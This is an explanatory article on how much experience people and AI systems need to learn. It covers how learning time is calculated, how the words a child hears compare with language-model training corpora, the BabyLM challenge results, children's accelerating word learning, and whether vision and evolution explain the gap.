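# Human and machine sample efficiency, and what it implies for the speed of learning

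## What sample efficiency is and how learning time is reckoned

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, given what it already knows. Machine learning researchers also call it data efficiency. A sample is one unit of experience, such as a word heard, an action taken in a game, a demonstration or an experiment. Comparisons of people with AI systems often mention sample efficiency because the gap looks so large. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts a child's exposure at under 100 million words by age 13, and typical language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times more.

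A learner that needs a million samples may still finish before one that needs fewer if it can gather them all at once, so samples and time need to be counted separately.

Most of the machines in these comparisons are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives rewards, and its own attempts serve as the training data.

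### Samples, error and priors

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defined an algorithm's sample efficiency on a task as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a fixed score. An algorithm that needs twice as many samples is therefore half as efficient. Dorner held the score fixed, rather than the number of samples, because scores are hard to compare. Twice as many points in a video game need not mean playing twice as well.

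An equivalent definition uses error. Let n be the smallest number of samples that brings the learner's error on new cases below a chosen threshold. Because samples vary by chance, theorists usually require this to happen with high probability, say in 95 runs out of 100. The size of n depends on the task, the threshold, and the learner's prior, which is whatever the learner brings to the task that makes some answers more likely than others before any data arrive.

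A guessing game shows how much the prior matters. Someone picks one of 1,024 rules, and the learner asks yes/no questions to find out which. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rules, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the learner needs at least 10 answers to be sure of identifying the rule. A learner who already knows that the rule is one of a particular 8 needs only 3. The two may reason equally well, but the second starts with 7 answers' worth of information, which somebody or something had to acquire earlier. More generally, identifying a rule to which the learner gives prior probability q takes about log₂(1/q) well-chosen questions.

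A learner who chooses questions badly needs far more of them, and one who asks about the rules one at a time may need 1,023. A prior can also be wrong. If the true rule is outside the favoured 8, learners who consider only those will never find it, however many answers they get.

A learner needs some prior, because without assumptions it has no reason to expect the next case to resemble the last. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. On this view, skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can raise it by building in knowledge of the task or adding data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With unlimited practice data,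 it could handle any video game but would hardly generalise. Knowledge that a programmer builds in is easy to overlook, because it isn't included in a count of the program's own samples.

### What moves the ratio

Any ratio between human and machine sample efficiency depends on the unit used to measure experience, the performance threshold, and which earlier learning is counted. Changing any one of these can change the ratio by orders of magnitude.

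Dorner's figures for Atari video games, a standard test of reinforcement learning, show that one system can train on far more frames than another and still finish sooner. DQN, a system from 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second (Dorner prints hours instead of days, which must be a slip). MuZero, from 2019, used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play. That is 100 times as much experience, but MuZero finished training in 12 hours, while DQN took nine and a half days. The two systems reached different final scores, so neither comparison measures efficiency in Dorner's sense.

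ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for people and AI agents, uses actions as the unit. Action efficiency compares the number of actions a player needs to solve a new level with the number people need. ARC Prize counts only a player's first run, so that memory of an earlier attempt is not mistaken for quick learning. The measure excludes thinking time between moves. A count of words omits everything a child sees and touches, which a count in bits would include.

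The threshold matters because learning curves flatten. For many neural networks, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. This is an example of a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. If error is proportional to n^(−a), where n is the amount of data, halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. That is 4 times as much when a is 0.5 and 1,024 times when a is 0.1. Two researchers with modestly different standards of "good enough" can therefore report very different ratios for the same pair of learners.

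Performance standards differ in breadth as well as difficulty. OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Chollet points out that it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and that players well short of champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. The practice was therefore enough for human-level play in the restricted game against opponents new to the system, but the sample count for the full game is unknown because the system never reached human level at it.

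Earlier learning probably causes the most confusion. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured its effect directly in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained networks to predict Python code, some from random weights and some after training on ordinary text. In one example, a network of 40 million parameters was trained on the text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. To do as well from scratch, a network of the same size would have needed about 1,000 times as much Python, or some 300 million characters. The text collection held 24 billion characters, so the first network's total is 300,000 characters if only the Python is counted, and more than 24 billion if the text is included.

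The advantage of pretraining shrinks as task data accumulate. In the formula Hernandez and colleagues fitted, ten times as much Python data divides the multiplier by about 6.6. Small networks with plenty of Python data even performed worse if they had first trained on text. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and it is an example of a prior hindering learning.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that sample efficiency is poorly defined until one specifies the priors. One remedy is to make the learners' priors more alike. Prinster (2019), in *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, put both kinds of learner through initial learning stages before comparing them on a suite of tasks. This controls for what an experimenter can teach, but people still bring everything they learned before the experiment.

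### The stages of learning

It helps to set the human stages beside the machine ones.

| Stage | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before any individual experience | Evolution shapes the genes that guide the brain's wiring | Design: engineers choose the network's structure and training method |
| Broad learning | Childhood, including school | Pretraining: the network learns to predict a huge body of text or other data |
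| The task itself, over weeks or months | Lessons and practice | Fine-tuning: further training changes the pretrained weights for particular tasks |
| The task itself, on the spot | Instructions, a few examples, first attempts | In-context learning: the model picks up the task from its current input, with no change to its weights |

The table's pairings of human and machine learning are only loose. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes animal learning as two nested loops: evolution over generations, and learning within an individual's lifetime. Training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples. The table therefore pairs pretraining with childhood, but pretraining also does some of what evolution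 does for animals, and how much is disputed.

Machines look most like quick human learners when they learn in context. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes giving a model an instruction, a few demonstrations or both, then having it complete further instances of the task. In one test, models had to remove random symbols from a word, and larger models improved more with each added example. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge that language models are many orders of magnitude less sample-efficient than people in pretraining, and much better in context, though still well behind people. A person who practises keeps at least some of the benefit, but what a model learns in context is lost once the input is removed, unless someone stores it or trains it into the weights.

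### Total cost and marginal cost

The total experience behind a skill counts everything that contributed to it since the learner's education began. The marginal experience is the extra amount the learner needs to acquire one more skill once that education is in place. A learner can need a lot of experience by one measure and little by the other.

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that current AI systems are inefficient on both counts. If pretraining is how a model catches up with evolution, its trillions of tokens should not count against it, but it should then learn new skills easily. Instead, Patel writes, each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who produce worked examples and marking guides. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or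 twice. An educated person does not need "100 different professors" to learn another programming language. That number is rhetorical, but AI companies do pay billions of dollars a year for expert labour.

The *Dissolving* essay gives examples of models learning quickly. A leading model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a new software interface correctly after processing its documentation once. These observations are compatible with Patel's, because Patel measures what it takes to train in a lasting skill at professional standard, whereas the essay measures what a pretrained model needs to get started in context. An estimate of what it takes to learn one additional skill should therefore specify the stage of learning and the threshold of performance, as should an estimate of the total.

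Copying a trained network also lowers the number of samples used per copy. Say an education takes A samples and each further skill takes m. Every person who learns k such skills must use A + km samples. A company can train a network once and run u copies, so each copy's share is (A + km)/u. Patel accepts that "ludicrously inefficient" training can still be worthwhile when what a model learns serves billions of sessions. Lee and colleagues similarly note that the computing used for training is spread over a model's working life, while running the model takes more computing with every use. Copying doesn't make the first copy ready any sooner, so estimating when it will be ready requires a separate calculation of learning time.

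### A formula for learning time

The time a learner takes to reach a given level can be written as

T = r·c + e·max(n/p, r)

where

- n is the number of experiences needed;
- e is the time each experience takes in the world;
- p is how many experiences can run at once;
- r is the number of rounds that must follow one another, because each depends on the results of the one before;
- c is the thinking time per round.

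The formula is a simplification made for the comparisons that follow and does not come from a published source. Its first term is time spent thinking, and its second is time spent waiting for experiences to finish. Running n experiences p at a time takes n/p batches of length e, and the number of batches can never be less than the number of rounds. The formula assumes that all experiences are equally long and that the learner does not think while it waits. If thinking and waiting overlapped completely, T would fall by at most half.

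The guessing game shows why n and r are separate quantities. If the rules are numbered from 0 to 1,023 and each number is written as ten binary digits, the learner can ask about all ten digits at once, since no question depends on the answer to another. This takes ten experiences but only one round. A learner who waits for each answer before choosing the next question also uses ten experiences, but needs ten rounds.

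Network training has a measured version of this trade. At each training step the computer averages over a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights, and the steps have to happen in order. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that the number of steps S and the number of examples processed E, repeats included, roughly satisfy

(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

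Here S_min and E_min are the fewest steps and the fewest examples that can reach the chosen level of performance. Training in twice the minimum number of steps takes twice the minimum number of examples. Getting within 10 percent of the minimum number of steps takes eleven times the minimum number of examples. Bigger batches therefore reduce the number of steps only up to a point. The largest useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples in image recognition to millions in Dota.

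Signal speed, sample efficiency or access to the world could limit the pace of learning, and each affects different variables in the formula. Higher signal speed, meaning the learner takes in, processes and puts out information faster, lowers c. Better sample efficiency lowers n, and sometimes r, if the learner gets more out of each round. Better access to the world raises p, as a second laboratory would, or lowers e, as a faster experiment would. Whichever limit accounts for most of T is the binding constraint, and relaxing the others helps little. For example, thinking ten times faster saves less than 1 percent of the total time if thinking took up only 1 percent of it.

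If thinking took no time, T would still be e·max(n/p, r). If any number of experiences could run at once, T would still be r·(c + e), because the experiments in a dependent chain have to run one after another. Lowering n would then reduce T only if it also shortened the chain.

MuZero's ten years of play fitted into 12 hours because simulated games run fast and many can run at once, which makes e small and p large. Dorner notes that machines learning in the physical world are often fragile, slow or costly to run, so it is much harder there to make up for a large n with a small e and a large p. One way round this is to use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow an action. The learner can practise inside it, which takes more computation but requires fewer experiences from the physical world.

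Learners can also become more sample-efficient by thinking longer about the data they have. Lee and colleagues built language models that pause at intervals to reprocess the latest stretch of text, which they call sleep. On unfamiliar code, models that reprocessed each stretch twice matched the prediction error of an ordinary model while using 2.10 times less preceding text, and those that did so four times used 2.39 times less. Training them took roughly two and four times as much computing, respectively. In the formula, c went up and n came down, and whether this shortens T depends on which of the two terms was larger to begin with.

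## A child and a language model learning a first language

Language is a good place to start comparing people with machines, because researchers can count the words that a child and a language model each learn from. The totals differ by as much as people usually claim, but researchers can infer little from them about how many words either learner needs for a particular skill.

### Counting the words

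Estimates of how many words children hear are extrapolations from samples, because nobody has transcripts of whole childhoods for every kind of home. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put a soft upper bound at about a million words a month and a lower bound, for children in homes with little talk, at about 100,000. At those rates, a five-year-old has heard between 6 million and 60 million words. For age three, Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million. The average is lower, at about 20 million by the third birthday, based on transcripts from 42 children with about 1,537 words of adult speech an hour, or 561,000 a month at 12 waking hours a day.

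*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* starts from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up generously to 100 million by age 13. For adults, Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes 2,000 words an hour and gives a total of about 200 million tokens. Frank's 2023 upper bound for a 20-year-old is also about 200 million words, or 400 million for someone who has spent years reading two or three books a week.

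OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion in 2023. Many companies now keep the number secret. Patel estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table uses 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens as examples, or about 7.5 trillion and 75 trillion words.

| Human learner | Language heard or read | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
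|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| Three-year-old, upper bound | 40 million words | 190,000 | 1.9 million |
| Thirteen-year-old, BabyLM figure | 100 million words | 75,000 | 750,000 |
| Adult, Patel's figure | 200 million tokens | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million words | 19,000 | 190,000 |

So the ratio can range from about 20,000 to more than 10 million, above the BabyLM organisers' 2023 estimate. Most of the increase comes from bigger training corpora, which developers kept expanding because more text kept improving the models. The increase is therefore little reason to think that models have become much worse learners since then.

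A language model takes less time to learn than a child does. A child hears words one at a time at the pace of conversation, so in the formula for learning time p is about 1 and e is fixed. At the average rate, a child would need more than a million years to hear 7.5 trillion words. A model trains on text that already exists, and a data centre can process many stretches of it at once, so almost no time is spent waiting for data. A child with a quicker brain would still have to wait for people to talk, and could finish sooner only by learning more from each word.

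### What the extra text buys

These ratios compare learners that reach different levels. A leading model can write software and answer questions about law and medicine, which a child doesn't need to do to speak. Much of the model's training text is used to learn these additional abilities.

Children are also better at learning new tasks. Frank (2023) pointed out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while models trained on human-like amounts of text produced incoherent "autocomplete" at best and could not learn in context. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* when they tried to test small models by prompting alone. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms behind in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20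 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

Grammar takes much less text to learn. The standard test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that each differ in one grammatical point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. In the first BabyLM challenge, the best all-round model trained on 100 million words and scored 85 percent. Llama 2 trained on about 15,000 times as much text and scored 84. The scoring methods differed somewhat and the small model made many passes over its text, but Llama 2's extra text seems to have given it no advantage on this test.

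World knowledge is harder than grammar to learn from a small corpus. EWoK tests whether a model prefers plausible to implausible statements about everyday situations, and guessing scores 50 percent. The best entry in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) scored 58.4 percent. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026), a model's grammar score rose from 69.6 to 74.3 when its training text grew from 10 million to 37 million words, but its world knowledge score stayed within a point of chance.

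The early gains in grammar appear in Romanian as well as English. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports that Romanian models trained on 10 million words did better in every area of grammar than those trained on 1 million, with a gain of almost 18 points on negation. Some of the improvement could come from longer training, because each model made 20 passes over its corpus and a larger corpus therefore meant more training steps.

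### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child encounters. The 2023 round had a Strict track with 100 million words, a Strict-Small track with 10 million, and a Loose track that also allowed other data such as images or music. A little over half of the text supplied by the organisers was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly film subtitles. Only 5 percent was speech addressed to children, because few transcripts of such speech exist. Thirty-one teams entered 162 models.

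ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both text-only tracks that year. BERT-style models learn by filling in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, and ELC-BERT lets each layer of the network draw on all earlier layers in learned proportions. In 2024 they won again with GPT-BERT, which alternates between filling in blanks and predicting the next word. It scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and 81.2 percent after training on 10 million. Entries that used more computing tended to score higher, and no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline.

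Since 2025 the organisers have limited models to about ten passes over the same text. They had previously set no limit, but decided that hundreds of passes were too unlike childhood. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the Strict track was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts blanked out. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the Strict-Small winner, by Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser, which changes what it blanks out during training. A new Interaction track let models learn from a larger model's feedback, but none of its entries beat the Strict ones.

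The two winning text models scored 77 and 71 percent on BLiMP, according to a later compilation, well below GPT-BERT's results the year before. The cap on repetition is the most likely reason. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score under the same cap was 80.75 percent on 6 May 2026. Other methods of getting more from a fixed text can use more computation per pass.

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set out the rules for the latest round in *BabyLM Turns 4*. They merged the picture and interaction tracks into the text tracks because those two had drawn too few entries and no successes, and they added a Multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tests, which now include how closely a model's word probabilities match human reading times and whether it learns words in the same order as children. Edman and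 Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) led the Multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above the baseline. They used a larger network, let it work in single characters, and had another language model summarise and translate the training text.

The rules allow that last step, but it makes the word count harder to interpret. The model that rewrote the text had presumably trained on far more than 100 million words, and some of what that model learned about clear writing ends up in Qwenfant's data.

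Many teams train their models on simple sentences before harder ones, but these curricula have mostly been disappointing. The 2023 organisers called them largely unsuccessful, and they had a negative effect in the 2024 round. In 2025 they were again the most popular approach and again not the most effective. Orderings that adapt to the model's progress do better than ones a person fixes in advance. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a curriculum slightly lowered the BLiMP score but added 8.5 points on a supplementary test. The same paper's best model had the highest world-knowledge score in the Strict track at the time, a modest 59.54.

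It isn't clear that children get a curriculum either. Frank (2026) cites evidence that parents do not usually fine-tune their speech to a child's level, though other researchers have found that the sentences children hear become more complex as they get older.

The gap between the best entries and people depends on how the human score is calculated. BLiMP's usual human score, about 89 percent, is the average for 20 paid raters working separately, and GPT-BERT came within 2.5 points of it. Combining the raters' answers gives 96 percent. GPT-BERT's error fell from 18.8 percent with 10 million words of training text to 13.9 percent with 100 million. If each tenfold increase in words kept cutting the error by the same proportion, GPT-BERT would need about 450 million words to match the individual raters and more than a trillion to match their combined answers. Llama 2's score suggests that the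 trend does not hold that far, so these numbers are not forecasts.

### Rarer kinds of grammar

BLiMP mostly covers constructions that turn up in any large body of English. Linguists who argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar point to rarer ones. A child who hears "The boy who is tired can sing" has to work out that the question is "Can the boy who is tired sing?" and not "Is the boy who tired can sing?". The wrong question comes from moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, a rule that works for most simple sentences and so fits nearly everything the child hears. This is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, associated with Noam Chomsky.

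*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results on such constructions across earlier studies. Two kinds of network trained on about 10 million words of transcribed conversation with children chose the correct question rule only 26 and 15 percent of the time. GPT-2, an older next-word predictor that researchers often use at this scale, was tested on several disputed constructions in PoSH-Bench. It scored 65 percent after training on 10 million words and 69 percent after 50 million, but was hardly above chance on the benchmark's question-formation items at any size tested. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words.

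More text of the same kind did not help with questions, so it is hard to say how many words such a model would need, but an older result gives some idea. According to the first BabyLM findings, models similar to BERT need more than a billion words before they tend to generalise by grammatical structure rather than by surface features such as word order. That is at least 20 times what the five-year-old has heard.

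The evidence is limited, partly because Bazin and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and the studies they compare used different models and tests. GPT-2 is also weaker than the best BabyLM designs, by about 11 points on BLiMP at 100 million words, so the question-formation result may not hold for them. On the other hand, tests based on picking the better of two sentences may overstate the models' ability, since this is arguably easier than judging one sentence alone, which people can do.

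Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, were more optimistic after the first BabyLM round. They concluded that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means. This is closer to Bazin and colleagues' position than it looks, because most of the successes are on common constructions and most of the failures on rare ones. Bazin and colleagues argue only that small language models have not shown that grammar isn't innate, contrary to some researchers' claims. They do not take the failures as proof that it is.

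### Does child-directed speech help?

The comparisons that Bazin and colleagues collected give mixed evidence on whether language models learn better from the kind of language children hear. Adults talk to small children in short sentences about things in view, which is very different from a Wikipedia article. Yet GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either child transcripts or Wikipedia both scored 61 percent on BLiMP. On PoSH-Bench, models trained on a developmentally realistic mixture beat those trained on Wikipedia by 6 to 16 points, depending on the amount of text. *BLiMP-RO* compared equal samples of 238,600 Romanian words and found that children's books and subtitles were better training material than transcripts of talk with children.

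*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on what individual children heard. Twenty English-speaking families had recorded daily life with head-mounted cameras while their children were between 6 and 36 months old. The researchers transcribed the speech automatically and trained a separate model for each family, and further models on mixtures of families and on all of the data.

On a grammar test limited to simple vocabulary, GPT-2 averaged 55 percent when trained on one family's speech and scored 67 percent when trained on speech from all 20 families. Its scores on tests of word meaning and general knowledge stayed close to chance. Mixing speech from several families made little consistent difference when the amount of text was held constant. Still, some families' speech made better training data than its volume would predict. The features associated with better results included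 the spread of vocabulary and the way parent and child took turns.

The average family contributed about 142,000 tokens, less than a child hears in a week at the average rate, and all 20 families together contributed less than four months' worth. These scores therefore don't show that one child's experience is too little to learn from. The data are better suited to comparing kinds of speech, and here Feng and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave to individual words helped predict when children learned to say them.

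The order in which the 2026 BabyLM baseline learns words has a weak negative relation to the order in which children learn them. This result and Feng and colleagues' can both be right, because the BabyLM test follows words throughout training and measures them in ordinary web text, whereas Feng and colleagues measured them in the families' own conversations.

### Children speed up

All these comparisons count a word heard at ten months the same as a word heard at three years, but Frank (2026) argues that children, unlike language models, get more out of each word as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

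The data are vocabulary checklists that parents fill in, marking which of several hundred words their child says. Frank used five collections of these checklists, three from the United States and one each from Norway and Japan, covering 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. Every child had at least three checklists, because one is not enough to distinguish a child who started well from one who is speeding up.

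Frank's model pictures each word as a bucket that fills a drop at a time as the child hears language. The child becomes likely to say the word when the bucket is full. In odds, meaning the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't, the model is

odds = C · t^κ

where t is the child's age and C combines the word's difficulty with the child's baseline efficiency. Adults talk to children at a fairly steady rate between 8 and 36 months, which Frank checked in four sets of recordings, so age also stands for the number of words heard. If the exponent κ is 1, every drop is the same size and twice the experience gives twice the odds. If κ is above 1, later drops are bigger.

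The five datasets gave average exponents between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 25 percent chance of saying a word at 18 months, an exponent of 11.5 means that the chance rises to 50 percent in less than two months and to 75 percent before the child is 22 months old. With an exponent of 1, the child would be over 13 years old before the chance reached 75 percent. A version of the model without acceleration fits badly because it spreads the learning of these toddler words from 5 months to 21 years. Allowing for acceleration improved forecasts of a later checklist from five earlier ones for 92 percent of the Norwegian children tested.

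Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Frank measured single models as they trained, and also measured 180 separate models trained on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words upwards, so that repeated passes over the same text could not be mistaken for new experience. For each word, Frank tracked surprisal, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to the word where it occurred, and fitted an S-shaped curve to its decline. The median exponent of these curves was 1.16. Across whole vocabularies, each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, however much text the model had already been trained on.

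The gap between an exponent of 1 for machines and 11 for children is too large for small errors to explain, but several larger ones might. An obvious candidate is the difference in statistical methods, so Frank applied the machines' curve-fitting method to the children's data as well. This gave exponents of 6.3 to 10.2, or 10.4 to 13.8 after correcting for the blurring from averaging over children. Other neural network designs also gave exponents near 1. The starting point makes some difference too. If children only begin collecting useful evidence about words at 12 months, an exponent of 11.5 measured from birth becomes about 6 for a two-year-old, which is still far above 1.

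A harder problem is that the curves measure different things. Surprisal falls gradually, but a parent either ticks a word or doesn't, and a threshold like this can make steady learning look sudden. Suppose a child needs 50 useful encounters with a word before saying it. The encounters all count equally and arrive at random at a steady average rate. Around the time when the chance of having had all 50 is 50%, the odds rise as roughly the eleventh power of time, even though learning never speeds up. The size of Frank's exponent is therefore weak evidence by itself that later experience counts for more.

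The number of times children hear a word before they say it is better evidence, because it does not depend on how sharp the threshold is. Frank estimated this number from transcripts and found that it is lower for words children learn when they are older. Age accounts for 38 percent of the variation for nouns, but only 3 to 13 percent for verbs, descriptive words and function words. The checklists also leave out most rare words that children take years to learn, which could exaggerate the decline with age.

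Part of the explanation may be that children get better at pronouncing words. Parents report what a child says, and a child who understands a word may not yet be able to pronounce it. As the child's mouth and control of it mature, the child could start saying many known words within a short time. Frank acknowledges that the checklists partly measure general speaking ability and calls for direct tests of vocabulary. Parents' reports agree well with other measures of language, but this agreement does not distinguish knowing words from being able to say them.

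The acceleration, if it is real, could have more than one cause. Children's memory and processing speed improve greatly in the first three years, so some of the acceleration may come from growth that would happen whatever they heard. Children also use words they know to guess the meaning of new ones, which in this comparison means that their prior keeps improving. Frank thinks both contribute. An earlier modelling study that Frank cites found that help from known words could change the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by itself produce acceleration.

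The result for machines covers small models trained on at most 24 million words, which is too little text for in-context learning to appear. A large model can use a made-up word correctly after a single definition, which looks much like what the preschooler did with "ibex". Language models may therefore also come to learn words faster, but only after billions of words of training, and they don't keep a new word unless someone trains them on it.

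## Whether the senses and evolution account for the child's advantage

A child who has heard 100 million words has also spent years seeing, handling and moving among objects, and has a brain shaped by evolution. A language model starts from random weights and trains mostly on text. Either difference might explain why the child needs tens of thousands to millions of times fewer words.

### How much a child sees

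The best-known estimate of a child's sensory data comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life. Multiplying these gives about 1.15 petabytes (1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes). A corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each takes up 20 terabytes, so by this count a four-year-old has received about 58 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus.

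The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* revises most of these numbers. In 2006, Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second along roughly a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the essay counts the second eye as adding 20 percent. For the text, it uses 40 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest corpora used to train recent open models. It counts 4 bits of information per token, or about 1 bit per character.

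| | LeCun's estimate, age 4 | Revised estimate, age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 1 million, plus 20 percent for the second eye |
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Waking time | 16,000 hours | 56,000 hours |
| Visual data | 9.2 × 10¹⁵ bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Text corpus | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Ratio of visual data to text | 58 | 15 |

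The text totals match by coincidence, because the revised corpus has four times as many tokens and a quarter as many bits in each.

The ratio of 15 is very rough. It drops to about 4 if each token counts as the 16 bits it takes to store, and to 6 for a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. At age four, when most children already talk in sentences, the revised retinal rate gives only about 4 times as much data as the text corpus. The comparison also favours vision. The text figure of one bit per character leaves out what a good predictor can infer from context, while the retinal figure still includes a lot of repetition, since a child spends hours in the same few rooms. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, an earlier essay making the sensory argument, points out that text is repetitive too, because people write about the same subjects day after day.

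Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from all the senses between birth and adulthood. That is well below the size of a leading model's corpus. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second, while the retinal estimate is equivalent to the information in 3 million text tokens per second. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much of the retina's output is useful for learning, and more careful counting won't settle that.

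### People born blind or deafblind

If children learned language quickly because they receive so much visual data, children born blind should need far more speech than sighted children. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, compared vocabulary checklists for 40 blind children, aged 7 to 57 months, with those for 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average. Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing language input in the homes of blind and sighted children*, reported a delay of 7.5 months and said that about 20 percent of blind children were above the sighted median. They also cite evidence that blind adults are fluent.

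A delay of this kind can be used to estimate roughly how many more words a child needs to hear to make up for the lack of sight. At the average rate of 561,000 words a month, a child hears 3.4 to 4.2 million words in 6 to 7.5 months, which is less than a millionth of the words in a 10-trillion-token corpus. The estimate assumes that blind children hear speech at the average rate and that the delay comes from needing to hear more speech. But it would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for sight to explain the gap between children and language models.

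Sight matters more for some parts of language than others. According to the review *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, children whose blindness comes from the eyes rather than the brain learn complex sentences about as well as sighted children, but they start using pronouns productively only around age four and often swap "I" and "you". *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of early sensory experience, describes delays in how blind children share attention with another person and later in how they understand other people's points of view. Sighted children can partly learn these skills by watching faces.

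The strength of this evidence against the sensory explanation depends on how much data a blind child still receives. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, commented on the *Dissolving* essay that vision probably supplies more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain, though Byrnes was quoting from memory. If so, a blind 12-year-old would have received less than a sixth as much information as the text corpus contains. The essay's own guess is that the other senses might double the visual total, in which case a blind child would receive about half as much data as a sighted one. Blind children also move around, handle objects and talk with people who respond to them. Their fluency shows that learners can do without visual data, but not that they could do without a body or a social life.

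Patel and Byrnes both extend the argument to hearing. Patel reasons that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, yet are just as intelligent as hearing people. The token estimate needs to be backed by measurement, because a child of signing parents can receive language all day. Deaf children can do well without sound, but they need access to language. *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* reports that about 5 percent of deaf children are born into deaf, signing families, and that these children typically acquire language normally. Deaf children who get little access to any language can suffer lasting harm to their language and thinking. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that children with delayed access to language produced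 fewer words, in both spoken English and American Sign Language.

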